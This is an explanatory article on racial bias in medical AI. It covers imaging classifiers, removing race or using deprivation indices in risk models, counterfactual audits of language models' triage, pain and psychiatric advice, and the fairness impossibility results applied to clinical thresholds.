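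The remedy for a racial gap depends on its cause. If a shared threshold produces the gap, removing race from the features won't close it, but changing the threshold might. Lotfinia and colleagues describe how Lotter reduced a racial gap in missed diagnoses by setting a separate threshold for each X-ray view, which doesn't require knowing a patient's race.

All of these studies tested models on stored images and counted wrong answers. Whether a wrong answer delays someone's treatment depends on whether a radiologist catches it.

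### Fairness corrections at a new hospital

Developers can try to remove a race signal or close an error gap during training. Some methods give more weight to smaller groups, and others penalise the model whenever its features reveal race. Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 models on Boston X-rays, with ordinary training or one of five such methods. On new patients from the same hospital, several of the methods closed the gaps in missed diagnoses with little loss of accuracy. But as the racial gap in errors narrowed, the gap in how well the models' scores matched actual disease rates tended to widen.

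The improvement in fairness often did not carry over to other hospitals. The researchers tested the models on X-rays from those hospitals, across 16 combinations of a disease and a patient characteristic. In five combinations, the models that were fairer in Boston were less fair elsewhere, and in three more, fairness in Boston was only weakly related to fairness elsewhere. Accuracy carried over consistently. The study, *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2024.

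For example, a model trained at Stanford to recognise normal X-rays wrongly cleared sick men and sick women at almost the same rate there. In Boston, the same model's rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 points for women. A correction fitted to one hospital's mix of patients, machines and diseases can't allow for such uneven changes at another.

The best way to choose a model that would be fair at new hospitals was to pick one whose features contained little information about patients' demographics. Models chosen this way had smaller fairness gaps at new hospitals than models chosen for having the smallest gap at the original hospital. Removing demographic information may therefore be worthwhile even if it does little at the original hospital. For race, though, the evidence comes only from models moved from Boston to Stanford, because the other four datasets did not record race.

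A much simpler method had a similar but small effect. Sutariya and Petersen cropped X-rays to a box around the lungs before training on the Boston collection. On Stanford patients, the AUC for recovering race fell from 0.62 to 0.59, while the AUC for diagnosis fell only from 0.742 to 0.738. The average gap in diagnostic AUC between racial groups fell from 0.078 to 0.068. On Boston patients, cropping made no useful difference.

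In MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, Haoran Zhang, a lead researcher on the Yang study, advises hospitals to train models on their own data whenever they have enough. Many won't have enough, and some will have too few patients with a given disease in each racial group even to check a model.

### What deleting race hides

A hospital can leave race out of a model's inputs and still record it. Obermeyer and colleagues could show that the spending algorithm was biased only because the hospital kept patients' race in a separate record. Without that record, the algorithm would have been just as biased. Gichoya and colleagues and Velichkovska and colleagues both conclude that hospitals should collect race so that auditors can use it.

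Measuring racial gaps in a model's errors requires reliable records of patients' race. Health records often misstate it, and Were and colleagues add that the share of missing entries can vary widely between groups. If a clinic records some Black patients as White, the model's errors on them count towards the White total, and the gap looks smaller than it is.

Taking race out of the inputs can also make predictions worse for a group whose true risk differs. For example, suppose 1,000 patients have identical recorded inputs, but 900 are from Group A, with a true risk of 5%, and 100 are from Group B, with a true risk of 10%. A model without race as an input predicts the average, 5.5%, for everyone. That is half a point too high for Group A and 4.5 points too low for Group B. If the treatment threshold is 7.5%, nobody in Group B gets treated, although a model that included race would have put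 all of them above the threshold.

Two medical societies kept race in their calculators for chest surgery and osteoporotic fractures, according to *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (Adibi and Sadatsafavi, 2026). They kept it because removing it would have reduced accuracy more for some patients than for others, which they considered unfair to underserved patients. Other societies have removed race from their equations.

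Leaving race out can instead help if the recorded difference between groups is false. In the earlier diabetes example, both groups had a true risk of 10%, but clinics had diagnosed only 8% of Group A and 5% of Group B. A model that used race would estimate Group B's risk at 5%. A model without race, trained on equal numbers from each group, would estimate everyone's risk at 6.5%. That is closer to the truth for Group B and raises the group's average estimate above the 6% cutoff for a blood test. But if other inputs let the model tell the groups apart, its estimate for Group B will move back towards 5%.

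Whether to delete race therefore depends on why the groups' recorded outcomes differ, which developers can't tell from the records alone. Were and colleagues suggest including race only when it makes a model fairer and the developers understand what it stands for in their data.

### Postcodes and deprivation indices

Some developers replace race with a postcode or a deprivation index, which scores an area on conditions such as income, employment and housing. They aim to measure what race was standing in for. If poor housing raises the risk of asthma, for example, an index can capture some of that risk for tenants of every race.

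A deprivation index describes an area, though, not the individual people who live there. In a hypothetical city with 2,000 Black and 8,000 White patients, suppose 1,400 of the Black patients and 1,600 of the White patients live in deprived postcodes. A calculator that adds points for a deprived postcode would add them for 70% of Black patients and 20% of White patients.

| | Black patients | White patients |
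|---|---|---|
| Live in a deprived postcode and get the points | 1,400 | 1,600 |
| Live elsewhere and get no points | 600 | 6,400 |

If the extra risk comes from living in a deprived area, this is better than a race term, which would have missed the 1,600 White patients and added points for 600 Black patients who didn't need them. If the extra risk comes from something Black patients face wherever they live, such as doctors taking their symptoms less seriously, the calculator now underestimates the risk for those 600.

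Postcode also remains a clue to race. In this city, 47% of patients in deprived postcodes are Black, compared with 9% elsewhere. A model can use postcode to reproduce any racial pattern in the label, including a false one. The strength of this clue depends on how segregated the city is, so a calculator that works well in one city may perform differently in another.

A deprived postcode will usually raise a patient's score in a model trained to predict illness, but may lower it in a model trained to predict spending, as distance from a hospital can. Adding a deprivation index to the spending model could then move patients from deprived areas down the list for the help it was meant to bring them. Were and colleagues warn more generally that new variables can add noise or duplicate information a model already has. To check for either problem, a hospital has to compare the model's errors by race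 before and after adding the index, so it still needs to record race.

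## Do language models give different medical advice by race?

In recent tests, telling a language model that a patient is Black has usually made its triage advice more urgent, but has made little detectable difference to its advice about pain. The results look worse for psychiatric treatment plans and for the example patients that models invent. Nearly all of these tests used written cases, so they measure models' recommendations, not patient outcomes. Many of the effects are small enough to be hard to distinguish from the models' ordinary inconsistency.

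### How auditors test a model

A risk score has a fixed list of inputs, so an auditor can check whether race is one of them. A language model processes whatever text it receives, and a clinical note may state the patient's race or suggest it through a name. Researchers therefore run counterfactual audits, in which they give the model the same case several times and change only the patient's stated or implied identity. They might describe "a 38-year-old White man" with sudden pain in his side and blood in his urine, then change "White" to "Black", and ask both times whether he should get a strong opioid. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the answer changes.

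A flip rate alone doesn't show that race affects a model's answers, because language models usually pick each word partly at random and can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose that changing the patient's race changes the opioid decision in 12 of 100 cases. If the decision also changes in 12 of 100 cases when researchers send the White patient's case twice, the flips are not evidence that race matters. If it changes in only 2, race probably explains most of the other 10 flips. The rate at which a model changes its answer to an identical prompt is its noise floor.

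In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran 16 invented cases ten times each through a model that their software identified as Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025. Across six yes-or-no decisions, two runs of the same case disagreed 8.7% of the time. The rate was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the researchers gave the model no criteria. Across the six models they tested, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

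Those figures change how other results look. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite an audit in which adding demographic details changed 20.3% of six models' answers to medical exam questions. That sounds alarming, but some models disagree with themselves that often. In a small pilot by Bellibatlu and colleagues, 6 of 24 decisions changed when the patient became a Black woman on Medicaid, and 5 of 24 changed when the description stayed exactly the same. (The researchers later found that they had reworded some of the reference prompts, which may have added flips to both counts.)

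A flip rate close to the noise floor doesn't prove that a model is fair, either. For a yes-or-no decision, Bellibatlu and colleagues show that

expected flip rate = average of the two noise floors + (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the chances of a "yes" for the two versions of the patient. The noise floor for each version is 2p(1 − p), the chance that two runs disagree. If a model recommends an opioid 50% of the time for a White patient and 60% of the time for an identical Black patient, the floors are 50% and 48%, with an average of 49%. The expected flip rate is 50%. A ten-point racial gap in treatment has added one point to the flip rate, and an auditor could easily miss it.

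The direction of the flips is more informative. In 1,000 such pairs, the model would recommend the opioid only for the Black version in about 300 and only for the White version in about 200. If those 500 flips were only noise, they would split roughly evenly, and a 300 to 200 split would almost never happen.

Auditors can also reduce the noise by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls the randomness of each word choice. At a temperature of zero, three of the four models that the researchers ran on their own computer gave the same answers every time. A model they reached through an online service still gave different answers in 2.3% of comparisons. Removing the noise can exaggerate a gap. A model that would recommend a drug 51% of the time for one group and 49% for another may, at zero, always recommend it for the first group and never for the second. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore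 advise auditors to use the same settings as the hospital, run every version of a patient repeatedly, report each type of decision separately, and test whether the flips go more often in one direction.

### Race-based myths and stereotyped patients

Early audits found crude errors. In 2023, Omiye and colleagues asked four commercial models nine questions about race-based medical myths, such as the idea that Black people have thicker skin, and repeated each question five times. According to Young and Matthews, every model repeated some of the myths, and the answers varied between attempts. The review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* describes another early study, in which GPT-3.5 predicted a death rate of about 57% for White patients and 62% for Black patients.

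In 2024, Zack and colleagues showed that GPT-4, released the previous year, wrote stereotyped patient cases. In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), Docking, Li and colleagues repeated the test on two models from January 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. They asked each model to write 1,000 cases of American patients for each of 18 conditions, 36,000 cases in all, and compared the racial mix of the patients with US disease statistics.

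| | GPT-4 | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical excess of Black patients (median, percentage points) | 15 | 44 | 31 |
| Conditions with at least one racial group off by more than 20 points | 12 of 18 | 14 of 18 | 16 of 18 |

The GPT-4 figures come from the earlier study, so small differences in method may explain part of the gap, but the newer models were clearly no better. Black patients were over-represented in cases of conditions such as lupus, sarcoidosis (an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs) and high blood pressure.

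Part of the explanation may be that the models write a typical patient each time rather than representing everyone who has the disease. If 60% of people with a disease were Black, a model that always chose the most typical patient would make all of them Black, even if its information about the disease were accurate. But that can't explain an excess of Black patients in diseases where most patients are not Black. When Docking and colleagues read a sample of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, they found that it chose a patient's race because the disease was "more prevalent in" a group, without using any figures. A disease can be more prevalent among Black people even when most patients are not Black. For example, if a disease affects 3% of Black people and 1% of everyone else, and 14% of the population is Black, about two-thirds of the patients are not Black.

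Docking and colleagues tested how a model invents patients, not how it treats them, so their findings matter mainly for teaching. A student who learns from hundreds of invented cases may be slow to suspect sarcoidosis in a White patient. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* found a similar problem outside the United States. It compared three Chinese models, and Baichuan was more likely than Qwen and Ernie to under-represent ethnic minorities in teaching cases.

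### Emergency and psychiatric advice

Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes the largest audit of language models' medical advice, in which researchers gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. The models had to decide how urgent each case was, whether to order more tests, how to treat the patient and whether to assess the patient's mental health.

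Language models were more likely to recommend urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluations for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+, according to UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*. The review *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* adds that these patterns held in all nine models and after correction for the large number of comparisons. The models recommended a mental health assessment six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for other patients, and they were more likely to recommend a CT or MRI scan for patients with high incomes.

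The Mount Sinai team also ran 100 of the cases five times and found no significant difference between runs. As Bellibatlu and colleagues point out, this shows only that the overall totals were stable, because many individual answers can flip in both directions without changing them.

In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) ran 500 emergency cases with 32 patient labels through GPT-5, released in August 2025. The model did no better than GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and did worse on several measures. GPT-5 rated several marginalised groups as more urgent but recommended advanced tests, such as scans, for them less often.

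The clearest reports of worse advice for Black patients concern psychiatric treatment, although the evidence is thin. *Racial bias in AI-mediated psychiatric diagnosis and treatment* (2025) tested versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and NewMes-15, a medical model based on Llama 3, on ten cases. Each case came in three forms: one that didn't mention race, one with a name common among Black Americans, and one with the same name plus a statement that the patient was African American. Two psychologists rated the answers for bias from 0 to 3.

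Psychiatric diagnoses changed little with the patient's race, and *Schizophrenia Diagnoses By Large Language Models Show Highest Likelihood Of Racial Bias* reports that most had bias scores of 1.5 or below. Treatment plans scored worse, with most models reaching 2 or more for schizophrenia and anxiety, according to TechTarget's *Racial bias evident in psychiatric recommendations by LLMs*. In one case of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, ChatGPT and NewMes-15 recommended medication when the case did not mention race but omitted it when the patient was explicitly Black. For depression, Claude suggested guardianship, in which someone else makes a person's decisions, only when the patient was explicitly Black.

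These differences would be serious if they were reliable. But the psychologists scored 120 answers across ten cases, four models and three versions, so each model answered each version of each case only once. If a model omits the medication 30% of the time whatever the patient's race, there is a 21% chance (0.7 × 0.3) that it includes the drug in the neutral version and omits it in the Black version. With 40 pairs of answers to compare, several differences like this would occur by chance. The study is a good reason to repeat the test with many runs, but it can't establish the size of the bias.

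### Pain: no difference in 1,386 comparisons

Pain treatment is an obvious place to look for racial bias because American clinicians have long treated pain less fully in Black patients. In one experiment that Young and Matthews cite, half of the White medical students and junior doctors who took part believed myths about how Black and White bodies differ. The believers also gave a Black patient lower pain scores. The early language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 recommended different pain treatment by race and gender. By contrast, Mass General Brigham's *Generative AI Model Study Shows No Racial or Sex Differences* reports no such differences in opioid advice from GPT-4 and Gemini.

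Young and Matthews ran a larger test in November 2026. Their main study covered 17 models, some with more than one setting, for a total of 24 configurations. The models ranged from Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, to Beam, released in October 2026. Those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google included GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are small or cheap models from 2025. Each configuration assessed six short cases of acute pain, and 17 configurations also assessed 50 clinician-written cases from an existing test called Q-Pain. The patient was a White, Black, Hispanic or Asian man or woman, and the prompt either stated the patient's race and gender or gave only a name. Young and Matthews compared the pain ratings and opioid decisions for each identity with those for a White man.

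None of the 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. However, 672 of them came from the six short cases, which were in practice too few for any of those comparisons to reach significance. The result therefore rests on the other 714, from the Q-Pain cases.

A study can also miss a difference because it is too small, so Young and Matthews checked how large a gap their data could rule out. On the Q-Pain cases, they could rule out any difference of more than about a quarter of a point on a ten-point pain scale. The opioid results were less precise. In 229 of the 238 comparisons of how often a model offered an opioid, they could rule out a gap of ten percentage points, but they could often have missed a gap of five. More than half of the configurations offered a White man an opioid at least 95% of the time, which left little room to offer one more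 often to anyone else.

The researchers first ran a pilot in which each case included the patient's own rating, such as "9/10". The four models tested copied that number in 61% to 100% of their answers. An audit using such cases would find no racial gap because the models mostly repeated the rating and made little assessment of their own. The main test therefore described the patient's behaviour instead, such as pacing or lying still in a dark room.

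Gemma 3, a Google model from March 2025, gave slightly higher pain ratings to every other group than to White men, mostly because of one name, Greg Baker. The gap almost disappeared when the researchers compared those groups with the second White man, Todd Walsh. If the audit had used only one name for each group, the researchers could have concluded that the model took White men's pain less seriously.

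The answers varied far more between models than between patients. For the same White man, one model recommended the higher opioid dose in 6% of its Q-Pain answers and another did so in 93%. Even two copies of Gemma 3 differed by about 25 percentage points, probably because they ran on different software and stored the model's numbers with different precision. A hospital that tests one copy can't assume the results hold for the other.

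### Teams of models

Some developers now have several language models discuss a case before answering, hoping the models will correct one another's mistakes. *Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) tested whether this also corrects racial bias. The study used 120 real emergency cases from a Boston hospital and changed only the stated race. The models chose a triage level from 1, for a patient who needs resuscitation, to 5, for one who can safely wait.

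Each team consisted of five copies of one model. The copies first answered separately, then had two rounds in which they saw answers from other copies and could revise their own. A final step produced the decision from the five answers. The researchers tried sharing answers among all copies, between neighbours in a ring, along a chain, and through a central hub. They ran each of the 20 combinations of model and sharing method three times. The five models were Phi-4 and Llama 3.3, from December 2024, and Mistral Small 3.1, Qwen3 and MedGemma, from the spring of 2025.

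All 20 configurations rated Black patients as slightly more urgent on average than otherwise identical White patients, by 0.02 to 0.07 of a triage level. For example, when the Qwen3 models shared all their answers, they made the same decision for both patients in 331 of 360 pairs. They rated the Black patient more urgent in 23 pairs and the White patient more urgent in 6. The teams also tended to rate Hispanic and Asian patients as more urgent than White patients.

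Wang and colleagues did not measure how often a team changed its answer when given the same case again. But random variation would push some teams one way and some the other, so the consistent direction is good evidence that race had an effect. The evidence is weaker than 20 separate experiments would provide, because every team used the same cases and each model appeared in four teams.

A check of accuracy would have missed the problem, because two answers can be equally wrong in opposite directions. In the 60 cases with a recorded triage level, the average error for the Black and White versions differed by at most 0.044 of a level. But if the hospital recorded a level of 3, and the team gives 2 to the Black version and 4 to the White version, both are off by one and the Black patient is seen sooner.

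Wang and colleagues then removed every mention of race from the text that went to the final step. The gap changed by no more than about 0.02 in any configuration and often grew. The five models had already given their triage levels by then, and those differed by race. In one case, three of the five rated the Black version one level more urgent than the White version, and the other two rated both the same. After one round of discussion, those two had switched to the more urgent level, so the final step would have received five identical ratings with no sign that race had influenced them.

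Reading the models' explanations wouldn't help a clinician notice such differences either. In a rerun in which every model gave reasons, 62 of 720 pairs of cases received different triage levels for Black and White patients. None of the 1,983 explanations for those decisions mentioned race.

Combining several answers can widen a racial gap. Suppose a model recommends urgent care 55% of the time for a Black patient and 45% for an identical White patient. If a hospital asks the model five times and follows the majority, the figures become 59% and 41%. Voting cancels random errors but strengthens any bias that all five answers share. Real teams discuss their answers rather than simply vote, and in the study they widened the gap in some configurations and narrowed it in others.

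### More urgent care can also be unfair

A model that gives Black patients faster care because of their race can cause harm, even though Black patients often get less care. Emergency departments have limited beds and staff, so if two people arrive with the same chest pain and the model puts the Black patient ahead because of race, the White patient waits longer for no medical reason. The patient rated as more urgent may also have unnecessary tests or a night in hospital that costs money and carries its own risks. In the Mount Sinai audit, the extra recommendations included invasive procedures and mental health evaluations, which many people would not want without good reason.

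It may be reasonable for a model to add some urgency for Black patients. If triage staff tend to underrate these patients' symptoms, the notes may make them look less ill than they are, and the added urgency could bring them closer to the right level. A counterfactual audit can't test this because it keeps the notes identical. Researchers would have to compare the model's advice with what later happened to real patients. Even if staff in one hospital do underrate Black patients' symptoms, the model would add the same urgency in a hospital where they don't, and nobody would have chosen how much it adds. The psychiatric results suggest that the same racial label might lead to worse care in another department.

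### Why the audits disagree

The studies look contradictory partly because they tested different things on different models.

| Audit | Models and release dates | Task | Result for Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | Nine, including GPT-4o (May 2024) | Emergency advice | More urgent care, more invasive procedures and mental health evaluations |
| *Racial bias in AI-mediated psychiatric diagnosis and treatment* | Four, available by mid-2025 | Psychiatric diagnosis and treatment | Similar diagnoses, often worse treatment |
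| Docking and colleagues | o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 (both January 2025) | Inventing patients | Too many Black patients in most conditions |
| Omar and colleagues | GPT-5 (August 2025) | Emergency advice | Subgroup differences no smaller than with GPT-4o |
| Wang and colleagues | Five (December 2024 to May 2025) | Triage by teams | Slightly more urgent care |
| Young and Matthews | 17 (September 2024 to October 2026) | Pain ratings and opioids | No significant difference after correction |

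How much race affects a model's output depends heavily on the task. A model asked to invent a patient has to choose a race, so any stereotype can show directly. A model asked to rate the pain of someone with a broken thigh has strong clinical evidence to go on, and differences between the cases explained most of the variation in the pain ratings. Race may have more influence where the right answer is less clear, as in psychiatric treatment.

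Results also depend on how researchers signal race. Young and Matthews found that models rated Black patients' pain slightly higher than White patients' in 15 of 17 configurations when the prompt stated race, and in 12 of 17 when it gave only a name. The typical difference was two or three hundredths of a point. They suggest, but did not test, that safety training may teach models to take extra care when a prompt mentions race. They also cite an audit by Vohra and Ravikiran that changed only the names in hiring, lending and medical triage cases. None of its 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction.

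The triage and pain studies look further apart than they are because they used different statistical methods. Wang and colleagues counted how many configurations leaned the same way and did not test each gap for significance, while Young and Matthews applied a strict correction to every comparison. If Young and Matthews had counted directions instead, their 15 out of 17 would have looked like another consistent lean towards more care for Black patients. When they corrected only for the tests within each model, six differences were significant, and all six favoured Black patients. The largest of these for opioids came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a 2026 model, which offered Black men an opioid about ten percentage points more often than White men when it reasoned before answering.

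Newer models are not reliably fairer. The pain results have improved since GPT-3, but the newer reasoning models wrote more stereotyped patients than GPT-4, and GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4o on emergency cases. The audits in the table did not cover the flagship models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were selling in late 2026.

An audit that changes only the patient's race label and finds no difference can still miss unequal advice, because the rest of the record may differ too. Notes on Black patients, for example, may be worded more harshly. *Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that a single stigmatising sentence in a note moved models towards less intensive treatment. The nine models tested included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from early 2026. Young and Matthews cite a triage audit in which homelessness, substance use and psychiatric history led to harmful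 changes in priority, while race, language and insurance did not. Patients who use a chatbot at home also write in their own words, and other research has found that language models can discriminate based on dialect alone.

### Instructions, retrieval and pooling

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to be fair. In the Mount Sinai study, prompting reduced GPT-4o's bias in 67% of cases, according to UCSF, but did not remove it. In the model teams, adding an instruction to ignore race at the final step had almost no effect. Wang and colleagues also warned every model in the team, before it answered, that language models can rely on stereotypes, and told it to make the same decision regardless of demographic group. This widened the gap in 17 of 20 configurations. The warning may have drawn more attention to race, but the researchers did not test why it failed.

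Instructions did not prevent stereotyped patients either. Xing and Gouliev (2025), in *First, Do No Harm (with LLMs)*, told five models to follow US disease statistics and avoid stereotypes when inventing cases. The racial mix still differed significantly from those statistics for all ten diseases and all five models. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, came closest. One difficulty is that a model writing one patient at a time has no record of the earlier patients' races. A developer who needs a realistic mix could draw each patient's race at random from the real statistics and have the model write the rest.

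Retrieval gives a model relevant documents to consult before it answers. Xing and Gouliev tested retrieval on ten emergency cases, changing the patient's race and checking how highly each of five models ranked the three diagnoses that experts thought most important. Without retrieval, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 (December 2024) showed no significant racial differences, while Gemini 2.5 Pro showed two, Llama 3.3 showed four and Grok 3 showed eight.

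The researchers then gave DeepSeek V3 a web search and a collection of real cases with experts' lists of diagnoses. The average racial difference in ranking fell from about 0.26 to 0.16 of a place, but some other measures did not improve. This is weak evidence that retrieval reduces bias, because the model already had very little measurable bias and the collection contained the same kind of expert list used for scoring. A fairer test would have used Grok 3 and documents without such lists.

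The third approach is to pool several versions of the same patient. Wang and colleagues gave each of the five models in a team a different version, with the patient described as White, Black, Hispanic, Asian or of no stated race. The models then shared their answers. When every model received all the others' answers, the gap between the models given the Black and White versions was 67% to 94% smaller than the usual team's racial gap. In a chain, where each model received only one other answer, the gap often widened. The team makes one decision from the same five versions whoever the patient is, so that decision can't depend on the patient's stated race.

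Two much simpler methods achieve the same result. The researchers gave all five models a version of each case with no stated race, and separately averaged a team's decisions across the different versions. Both methods removed the gap by design and changed the average error by no more than 0.04 of a triage level. For a hospital that wants its triage advice to ignore stated race, deleting the patient's race before any model reads the case takes less computing than running five versions, and it works, unlike deleting it only at the last step.

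Wang and colleagues argue that pooling could still help when the text contains indirect clues to race, but they did not test this. Changing only the race label would leave a name, postcode or stigmatising remark in all five versions, where it could influence every answer. A developer would have to vary those details as well, and would first need to know which ones affect the model.

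## Can one tool be fair by every measure at once?

A tool that makes mistakes cannot pass every common test of fairness if one group has the illness more often than another. Researchers proved this in 2016 and 2017 during a dispute about American criminal courts, and the same math applies to a risk score in a clinic. A hospital therefore has to choose which kind of equality suits each decision, and some choices leave patients in every group worse off.

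### Three criteria

Most formal fairness tests are versions of independence, separation or sufficiency. Let S be the tool's score, A the patient's group and Y the outcome, such as whether the patient is ill. The symbol ⊥ between two of these means that knowing one gives no information about the other, and a vertical bar means "among people with the same".

Independence (S ⊥ A) means that the scores S have the same distribution in every group A, so a tool flags an equal share of patients in each group. This can suit hiring or university admissions, where the law may require equal proportions. It is harder to defend for a medical test, because a group with twice the rate of diabetes needs more follow-up.

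Separation (S ⊥ A | Y) requires scores to follow the same distribution in every group among people who are ill, and likewise among people who are healthy. A tool that flags patients by score then has equal false negative and false positive rates across groups, so ill people in one group are not missed more often than those in another.

Sufficiency (Y ⊥ A | S) means that patients with the same score have the same rate of illness in every group, so a clinician can read a score without knowing the patient's race. For a flag, it means that the share of flagged patients who are ill, the positive predictive value (PPV), is equal across groups. Calibration is stricter because the score must also match the actual rate of illness, so that in each group 10 of every 100 people with a score of 10% are ill.

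In the invented heart-risk example at the start, flags were about equally accurate in both groups, since 28% of flagged patients in Group A and 27% in Group B went on to have a heart attack or stroke. But the tool flagged fewer people in Group B and missed twice as many future cases there. A better score could have closed all of these gaps because both groups had the same number of cases, but no imperfect score can close them all when illness rates differ between groups.

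### Why the criteria conflict

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the score had labelled Black people high risk nearly twice as often as White people. The company behind COMPAS replied that Black and White defendants with high scores were equally likely to reoffend. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both findings could be true, because the recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants.

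The proof rests on one equation:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and p is prevalence, the share of the group that is ill. In a group of N people, the tool correctly flags N × p × (1 − FNR). For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV) / PPV false ones, or one if PPV is 50%. Dividing the number of false flags by the number of healthy people, N × (1 − p), gives the FPR.

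If two groups have the same PPV and the same false negative rate but different prevalence, their false positive rates must differ. With a PPV of 50% and a false negative rate of 20%, the equation gives a false positive rate of 8.9% for a group with 10% prevalence and 20% for a group with 20% prevalence.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 100 | 200 |
| Ill and flagged | 80 | 160 |
| Ill and missed | 20 | 40 |
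| Healthy | 900 | 800 |
| Healthy but flagged | 80 | 160 |
| Share of flagged patients who are ill | 50% | 50% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 8.9% | 20% |
| Share of the whole group flagged | 16% | 32% |

A healthy person in Group B is more than twice as likely to get a false alarm as one in Group A. Suppose a developer builds a tool that has an 8.9% false alarm rate in both groups and still finds 80% of the ill. It falsely flags only 71 people in Group B, so 69% of flagged patients in that group are ill, compared with 50% in Group A. A doctor who knows this has a good reason to take a flag more seriously in Group B, which means considering the patient's group again.

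Neither version satisfies independence. Even a perfect tool would fail it, because it would flag the 100 ill people in Group A and the 200 in Group B. If a hospital flagged 160 people in each group instead, it would miss at least 40 ill people in Group B.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that give a probability. They required the score to be calibrated in each group, and to have the same average across groups among people who are ill and among people who are healthy. A score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or if the groups have equal rates of illness. If the rates are equal, giving everybody the average risk meets the conditions, but it doesn't help tell who is ill. The proof doesn't depend on how the score is produced, so it applies to a doctor's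 estimates as well as a computer's.

The theorem does not show whether the conflict is large enough to matter. If 10% of one group and 11% of the other had the illness, the false positive rates in the example would be 8.9% and 9.9%, a difference few hospitals would worry about. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can come close to meeting all their conditions only when it is nearly perfect or the illness rates are nearly equal.

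The conflict can be large in medical imaging. In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) trained a model to recognise normal X-rays from a Boston hospital. At a shared threshold, it wrongly cleared sick Black patients more often than sick White patients, although its ranking and calibration were about equally good in both groups. Glocker and colleagues found that 38% of Black patients' scans and 29% of White patients' scans in that hospital's collection showed no abnormality. A "positive" here is a normal scan, so these percentages are the values of p. If PPV and false negative rates were equal, the equation would make the rate of false all-clears 1.5 times as high for Black patients. The arithmetic may explain much of the gap, but that does not help the sick patients whom the model clears.

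Medical societies have made little use of this research. Adibi and Sadatsafavi checked seven official documents that reconsidered race in clinical equations and found that none cited the main work on algorithmic fairness or used its terms. Papers from a leading fairness conference also rarely cited medical journals, which received only 1.3% of their citations over three years.

### Where a decision threshold comes from

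A hospital that can't satisfy every criterion can start from the decision instead. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), Corbett-Davies and Goel derive the threshold from the consequences of acting and not acting. Let r be a patient's true chance of being ill. Let B be how much better it is to act than not to act if the patient is ill, and C how much worse it is to act if the patient is healthy. Acting is the better choice on average when

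r × B > (1 − r) × C

which rearranges to

r > C / (B + C)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. A threshold of 2% implies that B is 49 times C. In screening, this makes finding one cancer early worth as much as avoiding 49 scans of people who don't have it. Among 50 people with a 2% risk, one has cancer on average and 49 do not, so the benefit of scanning them equals the harm.

The formula does not include race, so if B and C are the same for everyone and r is accurate, one threshold gives each person the better choice, whatever their group. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that treating people with similar risks similarly is usually the best starting point, and they would allow race or sex to be used in estimating r if that made the estimate more accurate.

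A single threshold usually produces unequal error rates, even when every risk estimate is correct. In the invented example below, each group has 1,000 people whose risk of lung cancer is either 5% or 1%, and the clinic screens everyone whose risk is above 2%.

| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| People with a 5% risk | 500 | 100 |
| People with a 1% risk | 500 | 900 |
| Cancers | 30 | 14 |
| Cancers among people not screened | 5 | 9 |
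| Share of cancers missed | 17% | 64% |

The clinic misses a far larger share of the cancers in Group D because most of that group's cancers occur among its many low-risk members. Screening those 900 people would find 9 cancers and scan 891 people who have none. By the 49-to-1 valuation, that would do about twice as much harm as good. An error rate averages over everyone on one side of the threshold, including people far from it, so it can differ between groups even when the clinic applies the same standard to each patient.

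### Lung-cancer screening

Coots and colleagues applied this reasoning to data from a large American screening trial. Annual CT scans can find lung cancer early, but they take time and cause anxiety, and a false alarm can lead to an invasive biopsy with complications. The researchers estimated each person's risk with an existing tool and used its recommended threshold of 2%. They also calculated which thresholds would equalise, across groups, either the share of people who qualify for screening or the share of cancers missed.

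| | Qualify at 2% | Cancers missed at 2% | Threshold for equal screening rates | Threshold for equal miss rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 62% | 13% | 2% | 2.1% |
| Black | 74% | 10% | about 2.6% | 2.3% |
| Hispanic | 36% | 44% | about 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Asian | 35% | 28% | about 1.2% | 1.3% |

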